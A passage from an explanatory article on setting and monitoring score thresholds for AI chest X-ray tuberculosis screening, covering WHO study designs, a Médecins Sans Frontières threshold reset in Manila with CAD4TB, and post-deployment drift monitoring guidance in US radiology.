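WHO's toolkit sets out a study in which everyone has both an X-ray and a sputum test, whatever the classifier's score. Its sample sizes are designed to measure sensitivity to within five percentage points, which takes many more people than measuring prevalence does. At a prevalence of 5%, the study needs 2,760 people to find 138 confirmed cases if the expected sensitivity is 90%, and 6,460 people to find 323 cases if it is 70%. The toolkit warns that the cost may become prohibitive where prevalence is below 1%.

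A smaller design selects known tuberculosis cases and people without the disease separately, and needs only 276 people for the 90% figure. But the researchers choose the share of cases, so the study cannot measure prevalence, and the selected patients may not resemble those the software will be used on.

The Stop TB Partnership describes strategies ranging from "set and forget", through reactive and repeated adjustment, to the full WHO study. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* that WHO's guidance favours choosing a target sensitivity and confirming it in a short local study. They add that programmes should check again after any substantial software update.

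WHO advises programmes to keep comparing the software's results with human readings and laboratory results after deployment, and to track the share of images the software reads as abnormal. It recommends tracking this share, which the confusion-matrix estimator also uses, as a supplement to laboratory confirmation.

### A threshold reset in Manila

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that changed its threshold twice in live use. Médecins Sans Frontières screened people from a mobile X-ray truck in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila, using CAD4TB, a product that scores images from 0 to 100.

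The team first scored 641 X-rays taken before the software arrived. Radiologists had referred 35% of the people X-rayed for a sputum test, and a threshold of 27 would have given the same referral rate. The team chose 25 to miss fewer cases. Up to 87 people were screened each day and the laboratory could handle 30 referrals, so the referral rate could not go much above 35%. It reached 37.5% in the first two weeks, and the team raised the threshold to 28.

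About eight months later, the team compared sputum results by score. Among people who scored 28 to 31, 7 of 473 tests were positive (1.5%), compared with 12 of 347 (3.5%) among those who scored 32 to 35. The team then raised the threshold to 32, which ended routine testing in the lower band, where finding one case took about 68 tests, and kept it in the upper band, where it took about 29.

| | Threshold 28 | Threshold 32 |
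|---|---|---|
| People screened | 7,994 | 5,658 |
| Referred because of their score | 32.6% | 24.7% |
| Positive among those tested | 15.2% | 17.4% |
| Cases found per 100 people screened | 4.9 | 4.2 |

Carnimeo and colleagues calculated that the second change would have avoided 402 tests in the earlier data and missed 7 of 340 cases. The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have avoided 1,579 tests but missed 88 cases, or 26%. The 15.5% in their discussion covers only the step from 50 to 60. These counts of missed cases are minimums, because people with low scores had a sputum test only if they had symptoms, and nobody knows how many cases the threshold of 28 had already missed.

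The team made both changes because of laboratory capacity and test results, not because it had measured a change in prevalence. Prevalence may still have fallen. Losing 2% of cases would explain a drop in yield only from 4.9 to 4.8 per 100 people, and the scores in the earlier data suggest that the new threshold should have cut referrals to about 27%, not 24.7%. Fewer cases among the people screened after July would explain both differences, though the difference in yield could also be chance. The team could choose a threshold without knowing whether prevalence had fallen, because the sputum results by score showed directly how many cases each extra test would find.

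### Monitoring guidance in the United States

In January 2025, the FDA published recommendations on marketing submissions and life-cycle management for AI-enabled device software. Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues (2026) cite them in *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology*, where they propose hospital monitoring that does not need immediate diagnoses. The monitoring tracks whether inputs and outputs are stable over time and how far predictions have moved from those at the start of use. An alarm leads to an investigation of the cause rather than an automatic correction.

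In one example, a scanner received a software update in week 6, and the classifier's outputs crossed the alarm limit in week 7. Staff paused the classifier, fixed a fault in how its input images were prepared, and retested it before switching it back on. The outputs were back to normal by week 10.
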